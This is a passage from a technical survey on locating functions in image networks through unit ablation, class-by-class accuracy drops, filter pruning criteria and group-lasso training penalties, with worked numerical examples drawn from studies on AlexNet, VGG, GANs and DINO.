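Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalised well to new images depended less on any particular unit. As the researchers deleted random units, networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to deletion and their channels less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that explaining a network through them could mislead. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so their results might not hold for features such as edges or textures.

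Averaging over classes also understates the importance of specialised units, as it did for the neuron that mattered mostly for the digit 1. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network that can no longer recognise one of them loses at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues mostly used loss, which has no upper limit, but an increase in loss on one class still shrinks when averaged over all of them.

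### Damage to one class at a time

A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, made similar deletions and measured the effect on accuracy for each class. Much of their evidence comes from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One filter in its fifth and last convolutional layer responded most strongly to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15.

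The test set had 200 photographs of each kind of place, or 73,000 in all. A fall of 23 points on youth hostels is 46 photographs, or 0.06% of the test set. The 30 lost bedrooms are another 0.04%. These two classes account for about half of the overall fall of 0.2 points, and the rest is the net change over the other 363 classes. Even if the network had recognised every youth hostel before the deletion and none afterwards, that alone would have lowered overall accuracy by only 0.27 points.

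Deleting other filters had similar effects. Deleting one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also hurt accuracy on fountains and hot springs. The affected classes depended on what the deleted filter responded to, whereas if some classes were just fragile, the same ones should suffer whichever filter is missing. For more than half of the filters in the fifth layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but deleting any single filter changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

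The figure for the worst-hit of 365 classes needs some caution, because with so many classes one will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by deleting a random direction instead of a filter. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. Deleting real filters damaged the worst-hit class more than this control did, even though chance affects both equally. This is good evidence that the filters in these layers align with something the network uses, as the theory of privileged bases would predict.

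They also deleted filters in groups. For a given class, they removed the filter whose deletion did the most damage, then the most damaging of those left, and so on. On average, the first five deletions lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points, and the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Since average class accuracy started at about 50%, ten deletions left it at around 10% or less. Deleting randomly chosen filters had almost no effect.

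Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier result that deleting more selective filters does less damage to overall accuracy, but they found that it does more damage to the worst-affected class. This supports the original measurements but contradicts the suggestion that selective units are unimportant. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the filters of three networks to predict, from properties such as class selectivity, which class a deletion would hurt most. It was right for 38% to 39% of the filters in two other networks, compared with about 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random.

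How much a class depends on one filter also varies with the training method. Batch normalisation reduced the damage that deleting a single filter did to the worst-hit class, and it did so in every convolutional layer. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had the same effect in the layer where Zhou and colleagues applied it. However, the preceding layer became more sensitive to single deletions, as if the specialised filters had moved there. Morcos and colleagues had used batch normalisation in nearly all their convolutional networks, which probably made selective filters look less important than they would in a plain AlexNet.

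### Comparing units within one layer

Like averaging over classes, pooling units from different layers caused problems. Morcos and colleagues had pooled them to calculate their headline correlations, and Amjad and colleagues showed that this can reverse the relationship between selectivity and importance.

They trained fully connected networks from different random starting points, with 50 copies for two of their datasets and 35 for the third. They ranked the neurons by mutual information, or by a selectivity measure based on how much a neuron's outputs for one class differ from its outputs overall. They then deleted neurons cumulatively in order of rank, because they expected redundancy to hide the effect of most single deletions.

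When all the neurons of a digit network were ranked together by how much information each had about the class, deleting the least informative ones first did more damage than deleting neurons at random. The least informative neurons were mostly in the first layer, where they detected general features that the second layer needed. Individual second-layer neurons had more information about the class, but many of them were redundant. The result therefore doesn't show that information about the class is harmful.

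Suppose two first-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 8 and 10 points. Two second-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. The more selective neuron matters more within each layer, but across all four neurons, the more selective ones appear to matter less. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

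When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons within each layer, deleting informative and selective neurons generally did more damage than deleting random ones, at least in networks with ReLUs. The relationship was weaker with batch normalisation or with a different nonlinearity.

This does not explain the whole disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues also checked their convolutional networks layer by layer and found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. Those networks used batch normalisation, though, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

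### When a deletion helps

Deleting a filter can improve accuracy on some classes. Zhou and colleagues saw small gains in a few classes, with no obvious connection to what the deleted filter detected. Meyes and colleagues found that a small digit network could get better at recognising 5s after losing one neuron or a pair. Deleting two particular neurons separately raised accuracy on 5s by 3.14 and 0.45 points, and deleting them together raised it by 5.16.

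A gain like this can occur without the network getting better at detecting 5s. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so lowering the score of another class can be enough. If a blurred 5 scores 2.0 as a 5 and 2.3 as a 3, the network classifies it as a 3. Deleting a neuron that contributed 0.5 to the score for 3 lowers that score to 1.8, and the network then classifies the image correctly although the score for 5 is unchanged.

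The same mechanism can produce misleading drops in accuracy. Deleting a filter that holds down the score for "hotel room" might make the network worse at recognising bedrooms, even if the filter responds to nothing in a bedroom. This may partly explain why, as Leavitt and Morcos observe about the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the class a deletion damages is not always the one the filter is selective for. Recording the class scores as well as accuracy would help to separate these cases.

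To test whether the same classes are localised in every network, Meyes and colleagues also trained 20 more copies of the digit network from different starting points and compared how much the damage to each digit varied with the neuron they deleted. On average, it varied more for 1s and 4s than for 2s, so 1s and 4s seemed to depend mostly on a few neurons, while 2s depended more evenly on the whole layer. Individual networks often departed from this pattern. A map of which digits depend on which neurons therefore describes one trained network, and another network with the same design and training data may need a different map.

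In a much larger network, VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues deleted groups of similar filters instead of single ones. Removing a quarter of the filters severely reduced accuracy in some layers, but in one layer it did hardly more damage than removing a tenth. The most important layers differed between classes, and accuracy on some classes improved here too. Although the network had depended on the deleted filters, the remaining ones could quickly learn to compensate. Even when a quarter of the filters were removed from either of the two most sensitive layers, one pass of further training brought top-five accuracy (the share of images for which the right class was among the network's five best guesses) back to within a point of its original level.

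### Training a network to do without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective filters, because it tests only whether the trained network relies on them. They added that a small effect from ablation can also be misleading if filters are redundant.

They changed selectivity during training instead. The class-selectivity index is differentiable, so they could add it to the training objective:

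loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. They trained 20 copies of a network at each setting.

Penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it fell steadily only when selectivity dropped below roughly 0.10. In a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, to around 25% in the 18-layer network at the strongest setting.

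Training could reduce the penalty without removing selectivity by rotating the network's features, as in the earlier example of two numbers mixed across two units. Each unit would look unselective, but a combination of units would still pick out one class. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations and found that these became less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about equally selective however strong the penalty was. Zhou and colleagues had deleted their bed filter from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, so hidden selectivity remains possible in the part of the network most relevant to this dispute.

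The experiment is strong evidence that a good classifier doesn't need units with high class selectivity. It provides much less evidence about whether an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, uses the selective units it has. Locating a capability means finding which units the ordinary network uses, so the class-by-class deletions are still the relevant evidence.

A unit with low class selectivity can also detect a clear feature shared by several classes, like the animal filter with a score of 0.29. Ukita (2018), cited by Leavitt and Morcos, found that deleting filters tuned to edges of a particular orientation hurt accuracy more than deleting less tuned ones. An edge detector can be very selective for orientation and still respond to nearly every class.

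### Filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) made shared features its main subject. The researchers studied a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. To find out what each filter detected, they marked the regions of test images where its activity was in the top 1%. A separate network outlined objects, parts, materials and colours in the same images. The researchers then scored each concept against each filter by dividing the area where their regions overlapped by the total area the two covered, and labelled the filter with the highest-scoring concept.

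In the last convolutional layer, the 512 filters matched 51 kinds of object as well as various parts, materials and colours. One filter detected aeroplanes, although the network had been trained only on labels for places, such as runways and hangars.

Bau and colleagues found that the four filters whose deletion most reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. They ranked the filters on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on different images, which avoided selecting filters that just happened to matter for the test images. Accuracy was measured on a balanced two-way test between ski resorts and all other places, where guessing gives 50%.

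| Filters deleted from the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts, two-way test | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 filters are necessary for recognising ski resorts and, within their layer, nearly sufficient. The other layers remained intact, so the result doesn't show that the 20 filters can recognise ski resorts by themselves. The pattern held on average across all 365 classes. Deleting a class's 20 most important filters reduced average accuracy on the two-way test to 53.0%, while deleting the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points.

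The small fall in overall accuracy makes the deletion look more specific to ski resorts than it may be. A fall of 0.7 points, averaged over 365 classes, amounts to about 256 points of class accuracy. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so other classes must have lost well over 100 points in total. The average doesn't show whether several hundred classes each lost a barely noticeable amount or a handful of snowy ones were severely damaged.

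Classes inevitably share some important filters. If each of the 365 classes has a list of 20 important filters, the lists have 7,300 places in total, so each of the 512 filters is on about 14 lists on average. Bau and colleagues also found that the filters that matched a concept most clearly mattered to many classes, while filters important to just one class were harder to interpret. So the filter that detects snow is better described as helping the network recognise many wintry scenes than as part of a ski-resort detector.

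### Removing trees from generated pictures

Class accuracy is an indirect test of a tree detector, since a network may classify a park correctly without detecting any trees. Image generators allow a more direct test, because the experimenter can count the trees in the output. Bau and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns random numbers into realistic pictures of churches and their surroundings. In one layer, they deleted the 20 filters whose activity best matched the trees in the pictures.

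Deleting these 20 filters reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Judged by eye, the effect was specific to trees. Buildings stayed as they were, and where a tree had stood in front of a wall, the network now drew the wall, with plausible windows. But almost half the tree area survived, so other parts of the network could also produce trees. A single filter can be even less essential. In a generator of kitchen pictures, one filter usually became active when the network drew a large window, but it was inactive in some pictures that had large windows.

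The 20 filters may not have been the best choice, either. *GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier account of the method, compares filters that match trees with filters chosen for their measured effect on trees, because a filter can be active wherever there is a tree without helping to draw it. Deletion can also improve a generator's pictures. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes doing this by finding and deleting the units that caused visible flaws.

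Bau and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, forcing 20 door filters to be highly active at a chosen spot. This produced doors on buildings, most easily where there was already a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently combine the door signal with information about the surroundings to determine whether a door appears.

### Newer networks

Most of this work is on convolutional networks from the 2010s. Transformers have since taken over many image tasks, and Hütten and colleagues applied the method to three that detect objects, DETR and its successors Deformable DETR and DINO. In DETR, damage to the encoder was the most harmful. The same damage to the encoder's self-attention had about half the effect in Deformable DETR and only a minor effect in DINO. Zeroing 30% of an attention component in any single DINO block hardly changed performance, which they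 attribute to a training rule in DINO that spreads knowledge across blocks.

Deleting single filters may therefore be less informative in newer designs, where more of the network can compensate. But these experiments zeroed random blocks of weights, so they would have missed a specialised unit unless a random draw removed most of it. Hütten and colleagues leave targeted deletions and dedicated class-level tests to future work.

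One result from Hütten and colleagues bears directly on the argument of Leavitt and Morcos. DINO's decoder starts from a set of learned vectors called content queries. Deleting all of them from the trained network left box placement unchanged and improved object naming by 1.15 points. They then trained a new DINO with the queries fixed at zero from the start. It scored 81.1% on box placement and 86.9% on naming, compared with 81.6% and 85.5% for a normally trained copy. DINO therefore didn't need the queries, either after training or to learn the task.

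Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, deleted individual weights, which they call neurons, instead of whole filters. They compared the 10% of weights with the largest values to the 10% whose deletion changed accuracy most. The two groups overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so the size of a single weight is a poor guide to its importance. For whole filters, however, Zhou and colleagues had found that the summed size of the weights predicted both overall and class-level damage fairly well. Summing over a filter may therefore preserve a signal that is very weak in any one weight.

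*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) applies class-by-class deletion to a general-purpose audio model. In a test on musical genres, switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected classification more than switching off random neurons. This extends the basic finding of Zhou and colleagues beyond images, although the 26 neurons covered two genres rather than one.

### From a damaged class to a located function

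Deleting a single filter is a good way to show that a particular class depends on that filter in one trained network. The evidence is solid where researchers compare the damage with that from deleting random filters or random directions, and it has held up against the objections about averages, layers and training.

Locating a whole function is much harder. Deleting AlexNet's bed filter lowered its score on youth hostels by 23 points, a large loss for one filter, but it typically took about ten deletions to remove most of that network's ability to recognise a class, and about 20 in VGG-16. The experiment measured how well AlexNet recognised places that tend to have beds, and no one tested whether it could still detect the beds themselves. Other filters may also have responded to pillows, blankets or bed frames. In the church pictures, the researchers could measure the trees directly, and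 even 20 filters accounted for only about half of them.

The results suggest that researchers should usually look for a small group of filters, chosen for one task and tested on many others. Pruning methods also produce such groups when they keep only the filters needed for a chosen behaviour.

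## Pruning image networks down to the filters one behaviour needs

To localise a behaviour with structured pruning, a researcher chooses images that require it, such as portraits for a network that identifies people, and scores every filter for its importance on those images. The researcher then removes filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, and plots performance against the share removed. If a layer can lose 90% of its filters before face recognition collapses, the remaining 10% is a candidate for the part of the layer that recognises faces.

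The filters left after pruning are only candidates for the ones the behaviour needs, because an oversized layer can still support the behaviour after losing many filters, whichever ones are removed. The researcher therefore needs a second performance curve for filters removed at random, and has to test the pruned network on other behaviours to check that the remaining filters are specific to this one.

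The surviving weights also have to stay unchanged. Engineers who prune for compression usually retrain the smaller network, which may give the remaining filters abilities they did not have before. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, rule this out by either keeping each part's original weights or setting them to zero, so whatever they extract was already present in the trained network.

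### Scoring filters by size, deletion and gradient

The score that takes the least computation is a filter's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. It is calculated without images, so it ranks filters the same way for faces, dogs and cars, which is a serious drawback for localisation. The norm also depends on an arbitrary scale. In a plain ReLU network, multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 10 and dividing the kernels applied to its channel by 10 makes the filter's norm ten times as large without changing the network's output. Even so, the norm predicted the damage from ablation fairly well in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

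The ablation score measures the damage directly but requires a separate run through the images for every filter. Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) report in *C-SWAP* that such a procedure takes about 50 minutes for a layer of 2,048 units.

An attribution score is much faster. One pass forwards and one backwards through the network give the gradient of the loss with respect to every activation and weight at once. If a quantity has the value *w* and the loss has slope *g* there, then following the slope in a straight line down to *w* = 0 gives

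estimated ablation score = −w × g

Pruning methods usually take the absolute value of the estimate, so that a large effect in either direction counts as important. The estimate is accurate when the loss is nearly linear between *w* and zero, but it can be useless when the loss curves.

### Where the gradient fails

Suppose the loss is ½(*w* − 2)² and training has reached the best value, *w* = 2. The slope there is *w* − 2 = 0, so the gradient-based attribution score is 0, the same as for a weight that does nothing. But removing the weight by setting it to 0 raises the loss from 0 to ½ × 4 = 2.

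This situation is common because training moves weights to where the average gradient is small. Second derivatives, which LeCun and colleagues used in an early pruning method, help here. Adding the curvature term ½w²h, where *h* is the second derivative, gives ½ × 4 × 1 = 2, which is correct in this case.

Another partial remedy is to take absolute values image by image. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 1)² on one image and ½(w − 3)² on another. Their average has the same shape as before, with its lowest point at *w* = 2. The slopes for the two images at that point are +1 and −1, which cancel if averaged. Taking the absolute value of w × g on each image first gives 2 for both, so the average score is 2. The true changes in loss are 0 and 4, which also average 2, but the agreement is a coincidence, since the estimate is wrong for both images.

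Confident predictions cause a similar failure. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, the right class leads by 10 points in raw score, and one filter adds 12 points to that lead. The probability of the right class is about 0.99995, so the loss is almost flat and the filter's attribution score is only about 0.0005. Deleting the filter leaves the right class 2 points behind and raises the loss by about 2.1.

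Hamblin and colleagues partly avoid these problems by differentiating the activity of a chosen filter instead of the loss. The network was not trained to minimise that activity, so there is no particular reason for its gradient to vanish. The linear approximation can still fail at any ReLU along the way.

### Why the necessary filters and the sufficient filters can differ

Removing the top-ranked filters tests necessity, and keeping only them tests sufficiency.

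Suppose a layer recognises wheels only if it has filter A and at least one of two near-duplicates, B1 and B2. Deleting A destroys the behaviour, while deleting only one duplicate has no effect. A ranking by ablation score therefore puts A at the top and gives both duplicates zero. But A is necessary, not sufficient. The smallest sufficient sets are A with B1 and A with B2, and the ranking doesn't show that A needs one of the duplicates.

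A filter can also be necessary in the intact network but absent from a smaller set that is sufficient. Suppose filter C responds to both wheels and plates, and filter D cancels the response to plates. Deleting D from the intact network makes it mistake plates for wheels, so D looks important. But if pruning has removed C and another filter detects wheels well enough, D has nothing to cancel and can be removed too.

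Bau and colleagues' 20 ski-resort filters did well on both tests, which is part of why the result is persuasive. Most pruning papers report only one of the two.

### Filters for faces and filters for objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) used the removal test on two tasks in one network. They trained a VGG-16 network to recognise 1,714 people and 423 object categories, with nothing in its design to separate the tasks. They then ranked filters by how much removing them damaged each task, and labelled the top 20% for each task as face filters or object filters. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters, this gave about 102 of each.

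Miao and Dobs (2025) report in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* that deleting the face filters in the same network lowered face accuracy from 92.54% to 30.45%. (They print the drop as 59.8 points, but the two accuracies differ by 62.1.) Deleting the object filters lowered object accuracy from 52.34% to 21.19%. Each deletion mainly hurt its own task, a double dissociation. The separation was especially clear in the last convolutional layer. Dobs and Martinez's team also found separation for other visual categories, but to varying degrees, so faces may be an unusually favourable case.

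Without its face filters, the network was still right 30% of the time, compared with 0.06% for guessing among 1,714 people. The other 410 filters in the layer must therefore carry a good deal of information about who is in the picture. The face filters also make up a fifth of the layer, which is a large group compared with the 20 filters for ski resorts, although telling 1,714 people apart is a much broader task.

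Looking for filters that respond more to faces than to other things takes less computation than removing filters and measuring the damage. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, tried four common measures of this difference in response on the same network, and the one closest to the ranking by damage had a rank correlation with it of only 0.29 in absolute value. The measures also gave different estimates of how common face-selective filters are, with one picking out as many as 35% of the filters in a layer.

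Lado and Dobs then used each measure to select 96 filters and trained a simple classifier to identify 100 people from the filters' activity. All the sets worked about equally well. Lado and Dobs do not describe a comparison with 96 randomly picked filters, so it is unclear how much any of the measures helped. The results do suggest that several different sets of filters in that layer contain roughly the same information about identity. The network may rely on only some of this information, because a classifier trained afterwards can use information that the network's later layers don't.

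### The connections behind one filter

Hamblin and colleagues studied a narrower behaviour, the activity of one target filter, and looked in the earlier layers for the parts that produce it. They pruned kernels, which are finer than whole filters. Each kernel links one channel to one filter in the next layer, so the kernels that survive form a wiring diagram. The goal is to keep at most κ kernels while minimising

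Σ |f(x) − f̂(x)|

where f(x) is the target filter's activity on image *x* in the intact network, f̂(x) is its activity in the pruned one, and the sum runs over the chosen images. Trying every set of κ kernels is impossible, so Hamblin and colleagues scored each kernel and kept the κ highest. Their preferred score multiplies the kernel's output at each position by the gradient of the target's activity, takes the absolute value, and averages over positions.

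They tested 60 target filters in each of four standard image networks, plus a version of AlexNet they had trained further with a penalty on its kernels. For each target, they scored the kernels on 2,000 photographs and measured how well the pruned circuit's activity correlated with the original. Three gradient-based scores did about equally well, and all beat a score based on weight size. In the penalised AlexNet, all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original activity when only half of their relevant kernels remained.

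Some targets needed far fewer kernels. One filter in AlexNet's third layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it, and a circuit of 13 closely reproduced its responses. An image synthesised to excite the original filter looked complicated, but the 13 kernels mostly detected a magenta dot right of centre. A circuit this small comes close to explaining the filter, because a person can follow every step from the pixels to the response.

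Such a compact circuit is unusual. When Hamblin and colleagues kept only 0.1% of the kernels in the penalised AlexNet, about 81% of the circuits had no unbroken path from the image to the target. The correlation measure is also lenient. It would give a perfect score to a circuit that halved every response. Because they used the absolute value, it would also give a perfect score to one that reversed the sign of every response, although the network's later layers could not use a reversed signal in the same way. They also tested the circuits on the same 2,000 photographs they used for scoring, which tends to inflate the result.

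The choice of images matters as much as the choice of score. One filter in the fifth layer of the penalised AlexNet responded both to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to cylinders, this time measuring the actual difference in activity. The terrier circuit lost its response to cylinders well before it lost its response to terriers, and the cylinder circuit did the reverse. The two circuits shared most of their kernels in the first layer and diverged after that.

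Pruning might produce such a split however the images are divided, so they ran a control. They mixed the terriers and cylinders, divided the mixture at random into two halves and pruned for each half. The two circuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the response to the other half's images.

They found a less obvious division in a filter that detects concentric circles. A circuit pruned to preserve the filter's response to one quarter-circle still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but not to arcs at other angles. A second circuit, pruned for another angle, shared less than a tenth of its kernels with the first. Each circuit detects only part of a circle, so it would be misleading to call either one "the filters that detect circles". A narrow set of test images will tend to produce a small circuit and a narrow capability.

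### Testing again after each removal

A ranking made in the intact network goes out of date as pruning proceeds. In the wheel example, B1 and B2 both score zero, so pruning by the original ranking removes both and destroys the behaviour. If the pruner tests again after removing B1, it finds that B2 has become essential and keeps it.

In *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning* (2017), Abbasi-Asl and Yu score each filter by how much classification accuracy falls when it is removed, and iteratively prune the filters that matter least by this measure. Of the first 20 filters removed from AlexNet's first layer, 17 responded to colours instead of shapes. They interpret the removed filters as visually redundant, but AlexNet may still use colour.

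Strictly greedy pruning tests every remaining filter before each removal, which takes a lot of computation. Removing half of a layer of 512 filters this way takes 98,432 runs through the images. C-SWAP, the method of Bauvin and colleagues, works from the output layer back towards the input and tests each unit only once, in the network as pruned so far. If cutting a unit's outgoing connections does no significant harm, C-SWAP removes the unit before testing the next one.

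To decide, C-SWAP compares the probability of the correct class with and without the unit on 128 images per class, and runs a separate statistical test for each class at the 5% level. The average effect is

ξ = average of (p* − p) / p

where *p* is the probability of the correct class before the cut and *p\** the probability after it. A unit is *neutral* if no class shows a significant change. If at least one class does, the unit is *critical* when ξ is negative and *detrimental* when ξ is positive. C-SWAP removes neutral and detrimental units first, then critical ones in order of importance if the user wants a smaller network.

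| Network | Critical | Neutral | Detrimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 1.5% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.5% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.4% | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Vision transformer | 44.6% | 32.3% | 23.2% |

These labels are better suited to compressing a network than to mapping its functions. All four networks distinguished ten classes. If the ten tests were independent, a unit with no real average effect on any class would have a 40% chance of showing a significant change on at least one. Bauvin and colleagues accept these false positives because they would rather keep a useless unit than lose one that matters to a single class. When they pooled the classes into one test, C-SWAP removed too much and lost critical information, which fits the earlier evidence that averages hide specialised filters.

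The label "detrimental" needs even more care, because ξ measures relative change. Suppose cutting a unit lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.45 on nine images and raises it from 0.01 to 0.11 on a tenth. The relative change is −0.5 for each of the nine and +10 for the tenth, so the mean, ξ, is +0.55. The unit would count as detrimental even though cutting it made the network much worse on nine of the ten images.

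Retesting itself was valuable. Bauvin and colleagues scored each pruning method by plotting accuracy, measured without retraining, against the percentage of weights removed and taking the area under the curve. A larger area means the network kept more of its accuracy as weights were removed.

| Order of removal | ResNet-50 | Average of the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.8 | 27.4 |
| Smallest weights first | 24.0 | 29.1 |
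| Integrated gradients, an attribution method | 22.4 | 39.9 |
| C-SWAP's criterion, ranked once | 42.3 | 39.7 |
| C-SWAP, with testing during removal | 80.3 | 67.5 |

The last two rows use the same criterion, so the difference between them comes from testing during removal. In ResNet-50, pruning by weight size and every attribution method in the comparison did worse than random removal. A score that seems reasonable for single filters can evidently still give a poor order for removing hundreds. Testing during removal was not enough alone. Another progressive method, which Bauvin and colleagues adapted from work on finding circuits, averaged only 33.6.

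Hamblin and colleagues tested three gradient methods, and the one that recomputed its scores over ten rounds of pruning did about as well as the other two. They point out that each round approximates an approximation, so errors can accumulate. C-SWAP avoids this by removing each unit and measuring the effect. Hamblin and colleagues also had a different goal, which was to preserve one filter's activity rather than the whole network's accuracy. Either difference could explain why recomputing the scores helped so little.

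### Whether a pruned network is easier to understand

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau tested whether removing individual weights from ResNet-50 made the network easier to interpret. They counted the units that matched a recognisable concept, using the same kind of comparison that Bau and colleagues used to label filters. The count stayed about the same until more than 90% of the weights had been removed and accuracy had begun to fall, so by this measure pruning neither improved nor harmed interpretability up to that point.

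von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, reached a similar result with GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, and included structured pruning. Their measure was an automatic score of how well images that strongly or weakly excite a unit predict its response to new images. Its correlation with the share of the network they had pruned was only 0.092.

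Networks with about 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, could still score highly on this measure. Von Rad and Seuffert explain that a network that only sorts pictures by colour would have very predictable units but be nearly useless as a classifier. The measure concerns what activates a unit and provides little information about how the network reaches a correct answer.

### One adequate set among several

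If a group of filters survives pruning, sustains the behaviour alone and does poorly at everything else, that group is enough to produce the behaviour. The intact network may not rely mainly on it, though, and another group might have done as well. In the wheel example, whether B1 or B2 survives depends only on which one the pruner tests first.

Bauvin and colleagues shuffled the order in which C-SWAP tests units within each layer and found almost no effect on accuracy. This suggests that the order matters little for compression, but different units could survive each time and still give the same accuracy curve. Localisation therefore requires comparing the lists of surviving units. Pruning the wheel network in both orders leaves A and B2 the first time, and A and B1 the second. A appears in both lists and is necessary. B1 and B2 each appear in only one list because either can replace the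 other, and deleting both would show that the network needs at least one of them.

Retraining makes the surviving set even less distinctive, because the parts that remain need not have been important before pruning. Von Rad and Seuffert removed input channels from GoogLeNet's layers, retrained the network, and found that this worked remarkably well even when they chose the channels at random.

Miao and Dobs permanently set the face filters in the face network to zero, and in another version both the face and the object filters, while training the network further on both tasks. It recovered its original performance in each case. When they zeroed the filters only at the start and let them learn again, the object filters largely returned to their old function, as did the face filters if the network trained on both tasks. Training seems to produce the old division of labour readily, but the network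 can perform both tasks without it.

They did not identify which filters took over face recognition. They deleted the old object filters from a network that had recovered without its face filters, and object recognition suffered about as much as it had originally. They infer from this that face recognition had not moved into the object filters. A more direct test would be to check whether that deletion now also harms face recognition.

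The original result still holds despite this recovery, because it concerns the network before retraining. But the list of filters does not explain how the network recognises a face. Hamblin and colleagues came closer to an explanation because they could trace the computation through their 13 kernels and predict that a magenta dot would excite the filter. However, they were explaining the activity of a single filter in an early layer, which is a much simpler behaviour than telling 1,714 people apart.

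## Training penalties that remove whole filters: group lasso and its alternatives

Pruning ranks the filters of a finished network. A researcher can instead add a training penalty that drives whole filters to zero while the network learns its task. The best-known such penalty is the *group lasso*, which Yuan and Lin proposed for linear regression in 2006 and engineers later applied to neural networks. If a network trained this way on one behaviour ends up with only a few filters, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the behaviour is located in them, because the penalty also changes the network.

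### Why whole groups become exactly zero

Suppose the weights of each filter form one group. Training then minimises the loss plus λR, where

R = Σ_g √(Σ_i θ_i²)

The inner sum runs over the weights θ_i in group *g*, so each square root is the length of that group's weight vector, and R is the sum of these lengths. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Group lasso produces exact zeros because it penalises the length of each group of weights without squaring it. *Weight decay*, the most common training penalty, adds up squared lengths. The slope of a squared length shrinks with the weights, so weight decay pulls a group of length 0.01 towards zero only a hundredth as strongly as a group of length 1, and the group never quite reaches zero. The slope of the unsquared length is 1 for every nonzero group, so group lasso brings a small group to zero unless the loss pushes it away with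 a force greater than λ. The group then stays at zero as long as the gradient of the loss with respect to it has a length of at most λ.

One way to apply the penalty is to follow each ordinary training step with a shrinkage step, which subtracts a fixed amount *t* from every group's length and keeps its direction:

new group = old group × max(0, 1 − t / length)

With *t* = 1, the group (3, 4) has length 5, so the step multiplies it by 0.8 and gives (2.4, 3.2). The group (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, which is below the threshold, so both weights become zero.

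The *ordinary lasso* penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and its shrinkage step subtracts 1 from the size of each weight separately. Here are both, next to a weight-decay step that halves every weight:

| Group before the step | Group lasso | Ordinary lasso | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | (2, 3) | (1.5, 2) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.15, 0.2) |
| (0.8, 4) | (0.60, 3.02) | (0, 3) | (0.4, 2) |
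| (0.8, 0.8) | (0.09, 0.09) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4) |

In the third row, ordinary lasso removes the small weight and keeps the large one, so the filter has fewer weights but is still there. If lasso set 90% of a network's weights to zero at random, the chance of emptying a particular filter with 576 weights would be about 4 in 10^27. Real zeros cluster, but *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues, 2016) points out that a neuron can be removed only when all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero, and ordinary lasso does nothing to encourage this.

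A group's length also depends on how many weights it has. A filter with 576 weights of 0.1 has length 2.4, and one with 25 weights of 0.1 has length 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each would eliminate the small filter and take only about a fifth off the large one. Scardapane and colleagues therefore multiply each length by the square root of the number of weights in the group, |g|:

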